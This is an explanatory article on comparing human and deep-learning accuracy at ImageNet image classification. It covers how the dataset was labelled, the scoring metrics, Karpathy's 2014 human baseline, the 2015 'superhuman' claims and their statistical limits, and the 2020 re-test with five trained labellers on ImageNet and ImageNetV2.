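# Whether deep learning labels images better than people, and what benchmark comparisons show

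## ImageNet, its labels and the scores used to compare people with models

Image labelling, usually called image classification in computer science, is the task of naming what a picture shows. In most tests, a person or program sees an image and must choose a name for it from a fixed list. The test's creators have already given each image a reference label, and an answer counts as correct if it matches that label. The score is the share of correct answers.

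Most comparisons between people and machines at labelling images have used ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that researchers have trained and tested programs on since 2009. Its standard list has 1,000 classes, including coffee mug, volcano and about 120 breeds of dog. Early in 2015 researchers began to report that deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, labelled these photographs better than people did. A human baseline is the score of particular people, used as a standard for judging models. The baseline for those reports was one trained person's error rate of 5.1%, published in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). How much such a comparison proves depends on who the people were and how reliable the reference labels are, which in turn depends on how the collection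 was made.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's builders, a group at Princeton, took their class names from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that husky falls under working dog and working dog under dog. Each set stands for one meaning, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money have separate entries. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) counted this as an advantage over collections whose labels were whatever words people thought to type.

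Next they gathered candidate photographs by searching for the class names on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they ran several queries for each class. For whippet they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per class on average, but only about one search result in ten showed what the query named.

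In the third step, people removed the unsuitable candidates. The team used Amazon Mechanical Turk to hire crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and with little training. According to ImageNet's slides (2017), 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010; the team had earlier estimated that labelling at two images a second would take about 19 years. Each worker saw the definition of one class, with a link to Wikipedia, and a set of candidate photographs, and marked those that contained an object of that class. The team instructed workers to accept a photograph even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

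Workers disagreed, especially over fine distinctions, so the number of votes an image needed varied by class. For each class, at least ten workers judged an initial sample of images, and Deng and colleagues used their votes to calculate how likely an image was to belong to the class given its yes and no votes. With two yes votes and none against, an image was 97% likely to show a cat but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. Workers then voted one after another on each remaining candidate until that probability reached a preset level.

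The benchmark in general use is a subset of this collection. In 2010 the team began running a yearly competition on 1,000 classes, chosen so that none stands above another in the WordNet hierarchy, so a list that includes husky cannot also include dog. For the 2012 edition the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and they have not changed the list since. That edition has 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. It also has 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, or 50 and 100 per class, which the organisers newly collected by the same method. They did not release the test labels, and researchers today most often report scores on the validation images. Each training and validation image was released with a single label, its original ImageNet label.

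To check ImageNet's labels, Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people review a sample of the mammal and vehicle classes, and 99.7% of the images passed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 images from the competition's test set and found 5 errors, so about 99.7% were correct there too. Later audits found far more errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, a relabelling of all 50,000 validation images, which found that the reference label named something not in the image in about 12% of cases.

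### Why each photograph has one label

The search query that found an ImageNet photograph fixed its label before any worker looked at it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the benchmark's peculiarities to this fact. Workers could only accept or reject the label. They never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. Nobody asked them whether a photograph found under "desk" also showed a laptop. The competition's organisers knew that many photographs contained several objects from the class list, but judged it too expensive to mark every object in more than a million images.

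When an image shows several objects, the search query decides which one the label names, and a viewer might well have named a different one. Tsipras and colleagues asked new crowd workers to review 10,000 validation images, and the workers found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of them. In 650 of those, most workers picked something other than the original label as the main object. In a typical case, a photograph shows a pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet, and the label names the helmet while people name the military uniform.

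Classes that look alike cause a different problem. If a search for "Norwich terrier" returns a Norfolk terrier, a worker who is shown the definition of a Norwich terrier will probably say yes, because the dog more or less fits it, and the search engine's mistake becomes the reference label. The list has 24 breeds of terrier, and there is no reason to expect an untrained person to tell them all apart.

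### Three scores for one photograph

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one original label. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) includes a picture labelled desk for which screen, monitor and coffee mug would be just as correct. Volkov and colleagues show another whose only label is computer mouse, although their annotators recorded eight classes in it, including the space bar and a window shade.

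*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images on which the labeller's single answer equals the reference label. Since the competition's organisers knew that a labeller could not guess which of several objects the label named, they allowed five guesses and used *top-5 error*, the share of images on which none of the five equals the reference label. If $d_{ij}$ is 0 when guess $j$ for image $i$ matches the label and 1 when it does not, then over $N$ images

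$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j \le 5} d_{ij}.$$

*Multi-label accuracy* again allows only one guess, but more than one answer can be correct. People first list every label they judge valid for each image, and a guess counts if it is on the list. For the desk photograph, the list would be desk, laptop, notebook computer, mouse and coffee mug. (Laptop and notebook computer are separate ImageNet classes, which relabelling projects treat as interchangeable.) Four imaginary labellers would then score as follows.

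| First answer | Other four guesses | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desk | laptop, mouse, coffee mug, table lamp | correct | correct | correct |
| coffee mug | laptop, mouse, desk, table lamp | wrong | correct | correct |
| coffee mug | laptop, notebook computer, mouse, cup | wrong | wrong | correct |
| dining table | desk, bookcase, folding chair, table lamp | wrong | correct | wrong |

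Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong when the image's ImageNet label is missing from the labeller's five guesses. If a photo labelled "desk" also shows a mug, a laptop and a mouse, a labeller who lists those objects but omits "desk" is marked wrong, despite describing the picture well. A labeller who mistakes the desk for a dining table is marked right if "desk" is among the other guesses. Shankar and colleagues note that ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a labeller who can recognise a turtle but can't tell the classes apart can list all five and always be marked right on turtle images.

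Across 72 models, Shankar and colleagues found that multi-label accuracy was a median of 8.9 points above top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below top-5 accuracy. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old scores may be good enough for choosing between two networks. They are less reliable for comparing a network with a person, because a network trained on ImageNet's own images has had over a million chances to learn which object the label tends to name. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of this. When people picked a main object other than the one ImageNet had labeled, models still predicted the original label far more often than a random choice among the objects would.

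A weakness of multi-label accuracy is that someone has to decide which labels count as correct for each image. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had five people rate each proposed label. They discarded the 3,163 images for which no label survived, which left 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to mark every listed object, but the result came to depend on how hard each annotator searched for things a few dozen pixels wide, so they limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. Multi-label scores from different projects are therefore not directly comparable.

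### Which people "human" refers to

A comparison between people and models might first bring to mind the crowd workers who made ImageNet's labels. They answered a yes-or-no question about one class at a time, without having to choose among 1,000 classes. Their collective judgement is correct by definition when scored against the original labels, so showing that a model is better than they were requires more reliable labels.

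The 5.1% error is that of a trained annotator, who had studied the class list and practised before the test but was not a specialist in any of its subjects. Russakovsky and colleagues found the 1,000-way choice extremely hard for people without this preparation, mostly because they did not know that the right class was on the list. For example, few people shown a keyboard would think of answering "space bar", which is one of the classes. Comparing a trained network with the annotator therefore tests the person's eyesight and knowledge, but also how well the person has learned an odd list that the network always has available.

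A domain expert knows the subject of the images, as a radiologist knows scans or a botanist knows plants. When Shankar and colleagues could not settle a dog's breed, they asked a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. That experience helps in labelling terriers but not mugs. The term "expert" can be confusing because Russakovsky and colleagues also use it for their annotators, whose expertise was in the ImageNet list.

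The meaning of "better than humans" depends on which people the model is compared with. A model that outperforms crowd workers could take over cheap labelling work, and Volkov and colleagues report that, in their experience, a multimodal model alone now labels better than crowd workers without substantial training. A win over a trained annotator on ImageNet applies only to its 1,000 classes. Neither result is evidence that a model can identify birds better than an ornithologist or tumours better than a radiologist. Showing that would require testing the model against those specialists.

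### Three families of model

The machine side also needs dividing, since the programs in these comparisons work in quite different ways.

A *supervised classifier* is a network trained on images with reference labels to choose among a fixed list of classes. It cannot give an answer outside the list, and if it is trained on ImageNet, it learns patterns in how the dataset was labelled as well as what the objects look like.

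An *image-text model* learns from images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced one called CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million pairs from the internet to learn which text went with which image. To label a photograph, CLIP compares it with the name of every class and picks the best match, so it can use a new list of classes without new training.

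A *multimodal language model* is a language model, like those behind today's chatbots, that takes images as well as text and answers in words. If its answer is not on the list of classes, researchers have to match it to one, for instance by choosing the class name closest in meaning, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) do in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*.

Supervised classifiers, the oldest of the three families, still lead on ImageNet. In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues reported the top-1 accuracy of ten models against the original labels, leaving out images that show none of the 1,000 classes. The best supervised classifier, EVA-02, reached 91.3%, the best image-text model, a version of SigLIP 2, reached 86.7%, and the best multimodal language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached 72.5%. The order was the same for multi-label accuracy on the new ReImageNet labels,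 but the scores were closer, at 91.4%, 89.0% and 77.6%. EVA-02, which was trained on the original labels, gained only 0.1 points, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.4.

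## The first human test on ImageNet and the 2015 claims of superhuman accuracy

The 5.1% human error rate comes from a test that one researcher took himself, over about a week in the late summer of 2014. That year's ImageNet competition had just ended, and the winner, a supervised classifier from Google called GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7% on the 100,000 test images. Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford lab that organised the competition, thought this figure would make sense only next to a human one. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, described how he obtained it, and Russakovsky and colleagues published the formal results. (A ConvNet, or convolutional network, scans an image with small filters whose values it learns in training. GoogLeNet is one.)

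He had taken a similar test about four years earlier with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. He labelled 94% correctly, while the best program at the time reached 77%. By 2014 the best networks were at about 92%.

### The interface and the two annotators

Karpathy built a web page that showed one test image beside a list of all 1,000 classes, each with 13 example photographs from the training set. The list followed the WordNet hierarchy, which grouped related classes such as motor vehicles, and the annotator could scroll through it or search it by text. For each image the annotator clicked on five classes. GoogLeNet also had five guesses, but it had learned from up to 1,300 training images per class.

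Karpathy first considered using crowd workers to label the images, and then paid undergraduates, but the task proved very hard even for friends in the lab who had worked with the ImageNet classes for some time. He organised a labelling party for the lab's experts, and then wrote a version of the labelling page that used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list from 1,000 classes to about 100. People still overlooked the right class, and their error rates reached 13–15%. He decided that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to train himself.

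Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 images drawn at random from the test set. He averaged about one image a minute, so the test alone took roughly 25 hours. He recognised many images at once, but a breed of dog or a species of bird or monkey could take several minutes. He said he enjoyed only the first 200. A second person from the lab practised on 100 images and labelled 258 test images. Russakovsky and colleagues call the two annotators A1 and A2, and Karpathy's post shows that he was A1.

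### The scores

| | A1 (Karpathy) | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person and GoogLeNet both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Karpathy made 76 errors on his 1,500 images and GoogLeNet made 102. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, Russakovsky and colleagues used a z-test, which divides the difference between two error rates by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. With a pooled error rate of 5.93%,

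$$z = \frac{0.0680 - 0.0507}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.0593 \times 0.9407 / 1500}} \approx 2.0,$$

which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.022. If Karpathy and GoogLeNet had the same underlying error rate, he would get a lead this large about once in 45 tries.

This z-test treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, but Karpathy and GoogLeNet labelled the same images, so a paired test fits the experiment better. A paired test uses only the 118 images on which exactly one of them was right. Karpathy was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46, and a split at least this large in his favour would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The evidence that he beat GoogLeNet on this task is therefore somewhat stronger than the published p-value suggests.

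The other annotator, A2, did clearly worse than GoogLeNet. On the 32 images where exactly one of them was right, GoogLeNet was right on 24. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute about half of A2's errors to never having considered the correct class, and they conclude that a person needs a lot of training to compete on this benchmark. That is plausible, but two people are too few to show it. A1 had five times as much practice as A2 but may also have had more talent or patience, and the data cannot separate these effects.

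The two annotators had 204 images in common. Both were right on 174 of these, only A1 on 19, only A2 on 6 and neither on 5. Since they rarely failed on the same image, Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated the error of an "optimistic" human, who gets an image right whenever either annotator did. That error was 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images.

The 2.4% estimate is generous to the annotators, because in practice nobody would know which of the two to believe, and together they had up to ten different guesses per image against GoogLeNet's five. With only five errors in 204 images, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. On the other hand, Russakovsky and colleagues thought that two of the five errors came from wrong labels, which no annotator could be expected to match. It is reasonable to treat the result only as they did, as a hint that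 a group of people would make fewer errors than one person.

### What the person and the network got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues then went through the errors on A1's 1,500 images by hand and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of error | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not tell similar species or breeds apart | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Did not know the class was on the list | 18 (24%) | none |
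| Saw too few examples of the class | 4 (5%) | none |
| Several listed objects in the image | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
| Object very small or thin | none | 22 (21%) |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | none | 13 (13%) |
| Drawing, sculpture, toy or other abstract depiction | none | 6 (6%) |

The table leaves out a few wrong labels, which caused about the same number of errors on both sides, and some rarer causes of error, such as extreme close-ups, rotated images and objects that can be identified only by their printed text.

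About two-thirds of Karpathy's errors, 50 of 76, came from gaps in knowledge. He could see the animal clearly but did not know its species, or he forgot that the list had a class for the object. The 13 example images sometimes misled him. If every example of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, had a black coat, he might wrongly rule out a brown one. Russakovsky and colleagues expected that specialists would make many fewer species errors and that more practice would reduce the forgotten classes.

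Small or thin objects, image filters and abstract depictions caused 41 of GoogLeNet's 102 errors and none of Karpathy's. GoogLeNet missed sunglasses on a standing person, an ant on the stem of a flower and a quill in someone's hand. A person who sees a few feathers beside a hand can infer that the hand is probably holding a quill. GoogLeNet also had trouble with a computer-drawn robotic scorpion and the shadow of a child on a swing.

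The two error rates were less than two points apart, but GoogLeNet was far better at naming species, while Karpathy was better at recognising ordinary objects in awkward pictures. Their ranking depended on how many pictures of each type the benchmark contained, and ImageNet has many dog breeds. Karpathy would probably have had a larger lead on a benchmark with fewer breeds and more sketches.

Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that people would soon need a lot of effort, expertise and time to keep their lead over the best models.

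### The claims of February 2015

The human lead lasted about five months. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported an error of 5.98% and later 5.33%. Then, in early February 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing reported 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described this as the first published result to surpass humans on the benchmark, and its subtitle includes the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance".

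Their improvement came partly from a change to the units that make up a network. Each unit adds up its inputs, with weights, to get a number $y$ and then passes on some function of $y$. In the common type, called a rectifier, the unit passes on $y$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. He and colleagues let the network learn what to do with negative values:

$$f(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y > 0 \\ a\,y & \text{if } y \le 0 \end{cases}$$

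where training sets the slope $a$ along with the weights. In a 19-layer network this lowered the top-5 error from 6.51% to 6.28%.

He and colleagues also worked out better starting weights. A signal can grow or shrink at every layer, and over many layers it may explode or vanish, which stops the network from learning. They showed that the signal keeps a steady size through layers of rectifiers if the starting weights for a unit with $n$ inputs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. These weights let them train a 30-layer network that stalled completely under an earlier method, although the extra depth did not make it more accurate.

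The best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, worse than Karpathy's 5.1%. The 4.94% came from combining the predictions of six networks, and the competition's server scored it on the full test set. So the headline comparison was between six networks together and one person working alone. The only estimate for two people together was the optimistic 2.4%, on 204 images.

Within days a team at Google reported a 4.8% error rate on the test set, also by combining several networks, and described this as better than human raters. The team's main contribution was batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each layer during training. With it, one of the best image classifiers of the time reached its original accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

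He and colleagues wrote that a better score on this dataset does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and noted that the human figure came from one well-trained annotator and a sample of 1,500 images. Their networks labelled every test image correctly in 113 of the 1,000 classes, and the researchers gave the coucal, a bird, and the komondor, a dog, as examples of animals that the networks named correctly and most people could not. But the error was 49% for letter openers, 38% for spotlights and 36% for restaurants. The researchers thought people would have no difficulty with some of the images, including the spotlights, because the answer depends on understanding the scene. They added that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday categories in cases that are trivial for people.

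Microsoft's own announcement, Eckel's *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, repeated the caveat. It quotes Jian Sun, one of the researchers, as saying that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow while computers sometimes get this wrong, but that computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart. This agrees with the 2014 error analysis. But the announcement opens by saying that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" on the benchmark, and the press picked up that claim. VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google* described the 5.1% as the error rate "among humans".

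### How much the sample could show

The claim rests on the difference between 5.1% and 4.94%, which is 0.16 points. Karpathy labelled 1,500 images, and another 1,500 from the same test set would have given him a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how different. With 76 errors, the observed error rate is $\hat p = 76/1500 = 0.0507$, and the interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.0507 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0507 \times 0.9493}{1500}} \approx 0.0507 \pm 0.0111,$$

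or about 4.0% to 6.2%. Both machine scores from February 2015 lie inside it. On 1,500 images, an error of 4.94% is about 74 mistakes and an error of 4.8% is about 72, against Karpathy's 76. The machine scores come from 100,000 images, so their own sampling error is only about 0.13 points either way, and nearly all the uncertainty is on the human side.

His sample does not seem to have been unusually easy or hard, since GoogLeNet's error was 6.8% on it and 6.7% on the whole test set. But it was too small for a comparison this close. To narrow the interval to 0.16 points either way, Karpathy would have had to label about 72,000 images, which would take 1,200 hours at one a minute. A paired test would have needed fewer images if the new networks had labelled the same 1,500 as Karpathy, but Kaiming He and colleagues compared their score on the full test set with the published 5.1%. The February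 2015 results show that the best networks were about as accurate as Karpathy, but not which was better.

The interval also accounts only for the choice of images, and the choice of person made a much bigger difference. A2's 12.0% is nearly twice the top of the interval, and the people who tried the shortened list had error rates up to 15%. In an update to his post on 14 February 2015, Karpathy noted that several results had now passed his and wrote that the speed of progress astonished him. He also argued against thinking about the question in terms of one number, writing that "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." Accuracy improves with effort and expertise, so he was at a different point on the curve from his labmates, who had little training or patience. From the types of error he had made, he guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, and he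 put the optimistic limit at about 2%.

The last two figures are guesses, since nobody had assembled such a group. If 3% is about right, the networks of February 2015 were about level with an amateur who had practised on a few hundred images, and still well short of the best people could do. That description is more useful than "superhuman", and the information it relies on was available at the time.

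### How one score became the human level

Karpathy put his labelling page online so that others could try the task. On it he credited the 5.1% to "our best annotators", although only he had achieved that score. He mentions on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet".

The joke accurately describes how others have used his score. Charts of AI progress often include a horizontal line for human performance, and for ImageNet the available figure was 5.1%. Some publishers of these charts disclosed the figure's limits. The AI Index's annual survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, warned in a footnote to its ImageNet results that the human performance figure came from a single person annotating images and was not representative.

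AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses Karpathy's result to examine how long computers took to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. This matters to people who want to forecast how much warning there will be before AI overtakes humans at other tasks. For the bottom of the range, the researchers and a few friends, five people in all, tried Karpathy's interface and got between 74% and 89% of images right within five guesses, with a median of 81%. For the top, they used Karpathy's 5.1% error rate, or 94.9% accuracy.

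By this measure, AI went from beginner level to past trained human level in three years. AlexNet won the 2012 competition with an error of 15.3% and was the first entry to beat the median beginner. In 2015, a 152-layer network called ResNet passed the trained level with an error of 4.5% on the validation images. Reaching beginner level had taken more than 14 years, counting from an early image classifier of 1998.

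Both ends of this range are uncertain. AI Impacts pointed out that its five people were not a random sample, that they had no time limit and that nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do. The best of the five, with an error of 11%, did slightly better than A2, whom Russakovsky and colleagues counted as an expert annotator, so the boundary between untrained and trained is unclear. The uncertainty at the top of the range matters more. ResNet's 4.5% is inside the confidence interval for Karpathy's score, and if the top of the range were his guess of 3% for a group of experts, ResNet would not have reached it. The three years are better treated as a lower bound on the time AI took to cross the human range.

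The chart that opens the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still plots ImageNet results as a percentage of a "human baseline". It shows the best top-5 score of each year from 2012 to 2025, along with results on ten other benchmarks scaled the same way. The accompanying text lists ImageNet among the benchmarks on which leading systems meet or exceed established human performance. A footnote explains the scaling but omits the 2019 edition's warning about the single annotator, and neither the footnote nor the text identifies the people whose scores set the ImageNet baseline.

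The scaling also makes the progress since 2015 look small. If the baseline is still the 94.9% accuracy of 2014, the Microsoft result of 2015 is 100.2% on this chart, and a perfect model would reach 105.4%. All later progress has to fit into the roughly five points between them, so the ImageNet line looks almost flat. But the best single network that He and colleagues trained gave the original label as its first guess on 78.4% of validation images, while EVA-02, the best classifier in the 2026 tests on ImageNet, did so on 91.3%, leaving out images that show none of the classes.

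The best classifiers of 2026 would almost certainly beat Karpathy's 2014 score. It is much less certain when networks overtook trained people in general. Better evidence on that question came in 2020, when Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people and found that only the newest models of that year performed about as well as the best of them.

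## The 2020 re-test with five trained people, and later models on the same labels

Shankar and five colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and Google designed a stricter test than the one behind the 2014 human baseline. They had five people label the same 2,000 images with one guess per image, and checked by hand which answers were valid. Half of the images came from a newer test set called ImageNetV2.

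### ImageNetV2 and why models do worse on it

ImageNetV2 is a replication of ImageNet's validation set, built to test whether years of developing models against the same images had inflated their scores. Its builders collected new photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and had crowd workers judge them by ImageNet's original procedure. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported that top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

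Over-tuning to the old images was probably not the cause, because the newest models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, and they did not. The builders concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the models could not handle them. If so, trained people might also do worse on them, which the 2020 test could check.

### How the test worked

The researchers began in November 2018 by deciding which labels were correct for each image. They collected the first guesses of 72 models, published between 2012 and 2018, on 20,000 ImageNet validation images and 20,683 images from ImageNetV2. Many models gave the same answer, so there were 182,597 distinct predictions, about four and a half per image. Over three months, three of the researchers, known as A, B and C, marked each prediction correct or incorrect.

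Valid labels included any listed object in the picture, as well as synonyms and broader classes. An African elephant with tusks, for example, could also be labeled "tusker", ImageNet's class for animals with tusks. Some cases stayed unclear, such as a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea. The share of ImageNet images with more than one valid label was 18.2%, and those images had 2.3 valid labels on average.

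Training started in October 2019, after a break of six months, and two more of the researchers, D and E, joined. All five practised on ImageNet validation images outside the test pool and on none from ImageNetV2. They designed the training around the weaknesses that Russakovsky and colleagues had found in the 2014 annotators:

- To learn similar species, they took practice rounds made up only of terriers, monkeys, or electric rays and stingrays, with immediate feedback.
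- To avoid forgetting classes, they built a labelling page that let them search the list or browse it as a diagram.
- While labelling, they could look at 100 example images per class, compared with Karpathy's 13.

They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart, with detailed entries for 431 of the 1,000 classes.

The test ran from 19 December 2019 to 16 January 2020. Each person labelled 1,000 ImageNet and 1,000 ImageNetV2 images in shuffled order, using only the guide and the example images. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but some took up to 40 minutes. The median time for all 2,000 images was 36 hours, an average of about 65 seconds per image.

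The answer key covered only answers that models had given, so a person who named a valid object that no model had named would have been marked wrong. All five therefore reviewed the people's answers as well before scoring. They changed the labels of 680 of the 2,000 images, partly because training had taught them finer distinctions than they knew in 2018.

### Scores on the two test sets

The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. ResNet-50 is a standard network from 2015. AdvProp and FixRes are training methods, and here their names refer to the two strongest models in the comparison. The FixRes network was trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

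| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 (81.8–86.4) | 75.7 (73.2–78.7) |
| AdvProp | 93.6 (91.9–95.0) | 88.3 (86.5–90.6) |
| FixRes | 95.5 (94.0–96.7) | 89.6 (87.9–91.8) |
| Person A | 91.9 (90.0–93.5) | 91.1 (89.6–93.2) |
| Person B | 94.7 (93.1–96.0) | 93.9 (92.6–95.6) |
| Person C | 96.2 (94.9–97.3) | 96.7 (95.9–98.1) |
| Person D | 95.7 (94.3–96.9) | 94.8 (93.7–96.4) |
| Person E | 97.3 (96.0–98.2) | 96.5 (95.6–97.9) |

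On ImageNet the best model was in the middle of the human range. It beat A and B, was just behind C and D, and was 1.8 points behind E (p = 0.037 in a paired test). The evidence for E's lead is weaker than that p-value suggests, because the researchers singled out E, the best of five people, after seeing the scores.

Shankar and colleagues reported that their five labellers scored 3 to 9 points above the level models had reached in early 2015. With one guess per image and reviewed labels, even the weakest of the five was ahead of the networks that were said in February 2015 to have overtaken people.

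On ImageNetV2, all five people beat all the models. Each person's scores on the two test sets differed by less than a point, and C did slightly better on the new one. Every model lost about 5 to 8 points. FixRes lost 5.9, although it was trained on roughly a thousand times as many images as ImageNet's training set contains. Even B, the second-weakest person, beat it on ImageNetV2 by a margin that chance would produce about once in 5,000 tries.

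### Dogs, objects and easy pictures

ImageNet has 118 dog classes in this count, and 590 of its classes are objects rather than living things. Shankar and colleagues recalculated the scores separately without the dog classes, on the object classes only, and on "fast" images, which took a median of a minute or less to label. About three-quarters of the images were fast. Each cell gives the ImageNet score first and the ImageNetV2 score second.

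| | Without dogs | Objects only | Fast images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 / 76.8 | 82.5 / 72.8 | 86.8 / 79.6 |
| AdvProp | 94.1 / 89.3 | 92.3 / 86.7 | 94.9 / 91.3 |
| FixRes | 96.0 / 90.1 | 95.0 / 89.1 | 96.2 / 92.3 |
| Person A | 94.2 / 93.4 | 97.0 / 96.7 | 97.6 / 97.5 |
| Person B | 96.9 / 96.0 | 98.3 / 97.8 | 98.5 / 98.5 |
| Person C | 98.4 / 98.6 | 99.1 / 99.8 | 99.1 / 99.7 |
| Person D | 97.3 / 96.6 | 98.8 / 98.4 | 99.3 / 98.3 |
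| Person E | 98.7 / 97.3 | 98.8 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 98.6 |

Removing the dog classes raised the people's scores by almost two points on average and the best model's by half a point. To check that the dogs caused this, rather than the removal of classes in general, the researchers removed 118 classes at random, 1,000 times. No random removal changed the scores as much.

On objects, all five people beat the best model on both test sets. Person C did best, beating FixRes by 4.1 points on ImageNet and 10.7 points on ImageNetV2. (Two versions of the paper's abstract round the second gap to 10 and 11 points.) Judging by the scores, Person A knew the least about dogs and other animals. A ranked last of the five on the full set and gained 5 points when only objects counted.

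On the "fast" images, which people found easy, the best model got 7.7% wrong on ImageNetV2, while the weakest person got 2.5% wrong.

The images that all the people or all the models missed show the same split. All five people missed the same 10 images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two images, both of dogs, were on both lists. This matches the 2014 error analysis.

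### Labellers who judged their own answers

An obvious weakness of the test is that the people who took it also decided which labels were correct. All five were authors of the study, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to spend that much time on it. Four of the paper's six authors had also built ImageNetV2, so at least three of the five labellers had.

A, B and C had reviewed the test images and the models' answers to them, and might have remembered some. To guard against this, the researchers relied on the six-month gap and included D and E, who had never seen the images. Memory seems not to have helped much, since D and E averaged 96.5% on ImageNet, while A, B and C averaged 94.3%.

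It is harder to rule out that the final review favored the five people over the models. They could not see their own earlier answers while reviewing, and for each image they judged a mix of human answers and random model predictions. But someone who has decided that a dog is a Norfolk terrier will probably decide the same a few weeks later. All five also used the same guide, so a mistaken definition in it would have led them to give a wrong answer and then approve it. The models had learned their definitions from ImageNet's training labels instead, and would lose points wherever those definitions differed from the guide's.

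These problems probably favour the people, but nobody has measured by how much. They could account for E's 1.8-point lead on ImageNet. They are much less likely to explain the gaps on ImageNetV2 objects, because recognising an object such as a cup takes no special definition. On those images, the best model was wrong on 10.9% and the weakest person on 3.3%.

The five people were machine learning researchers with about two months of training, so their results are weak evidence of how untrained people or specialists would score. Shankar and colleagues expected longer training to raise human scores further.

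### How much of the drop on ImageNetV2 is real

Several researchers have since argued that models lose less on ImageNetV2 than the original 11 to 14 points suggest. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined how its builders had matched the difficulty of the old images using selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows its label. An estimate from a few workers is noisy, so images chosen for a high estimate tend to score lower when measured again. The new images were therefore less clear-cut than they had seemed. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

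This explains why the new images are harder for models, but people did about as well on them as before.

A second objection concerns the scoring. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues tested 315 models and found that top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. When they accepted any valid label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. They attribute much of the original drop to images with several objects, which are more common in ImageNetV2.

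Their result is hard to compare with the drop of 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues found, because their labels for the two test sets came from different projects. Those labels gave more than one valid answer for about 16% of ImageNet images and 48% of ImageNetV2 images. More valid answers make a test easier, so their drop may be smaller partly because the new set was labelled more generously. Shankar and colleagues had the same reviewers label both sets, and in samples of 1,000 images from each, they found more than one valid label for 30.0% of ImageNet images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images. The estimate from Shankar and colleagues seems more reliable, although it rests on a smaller sample.

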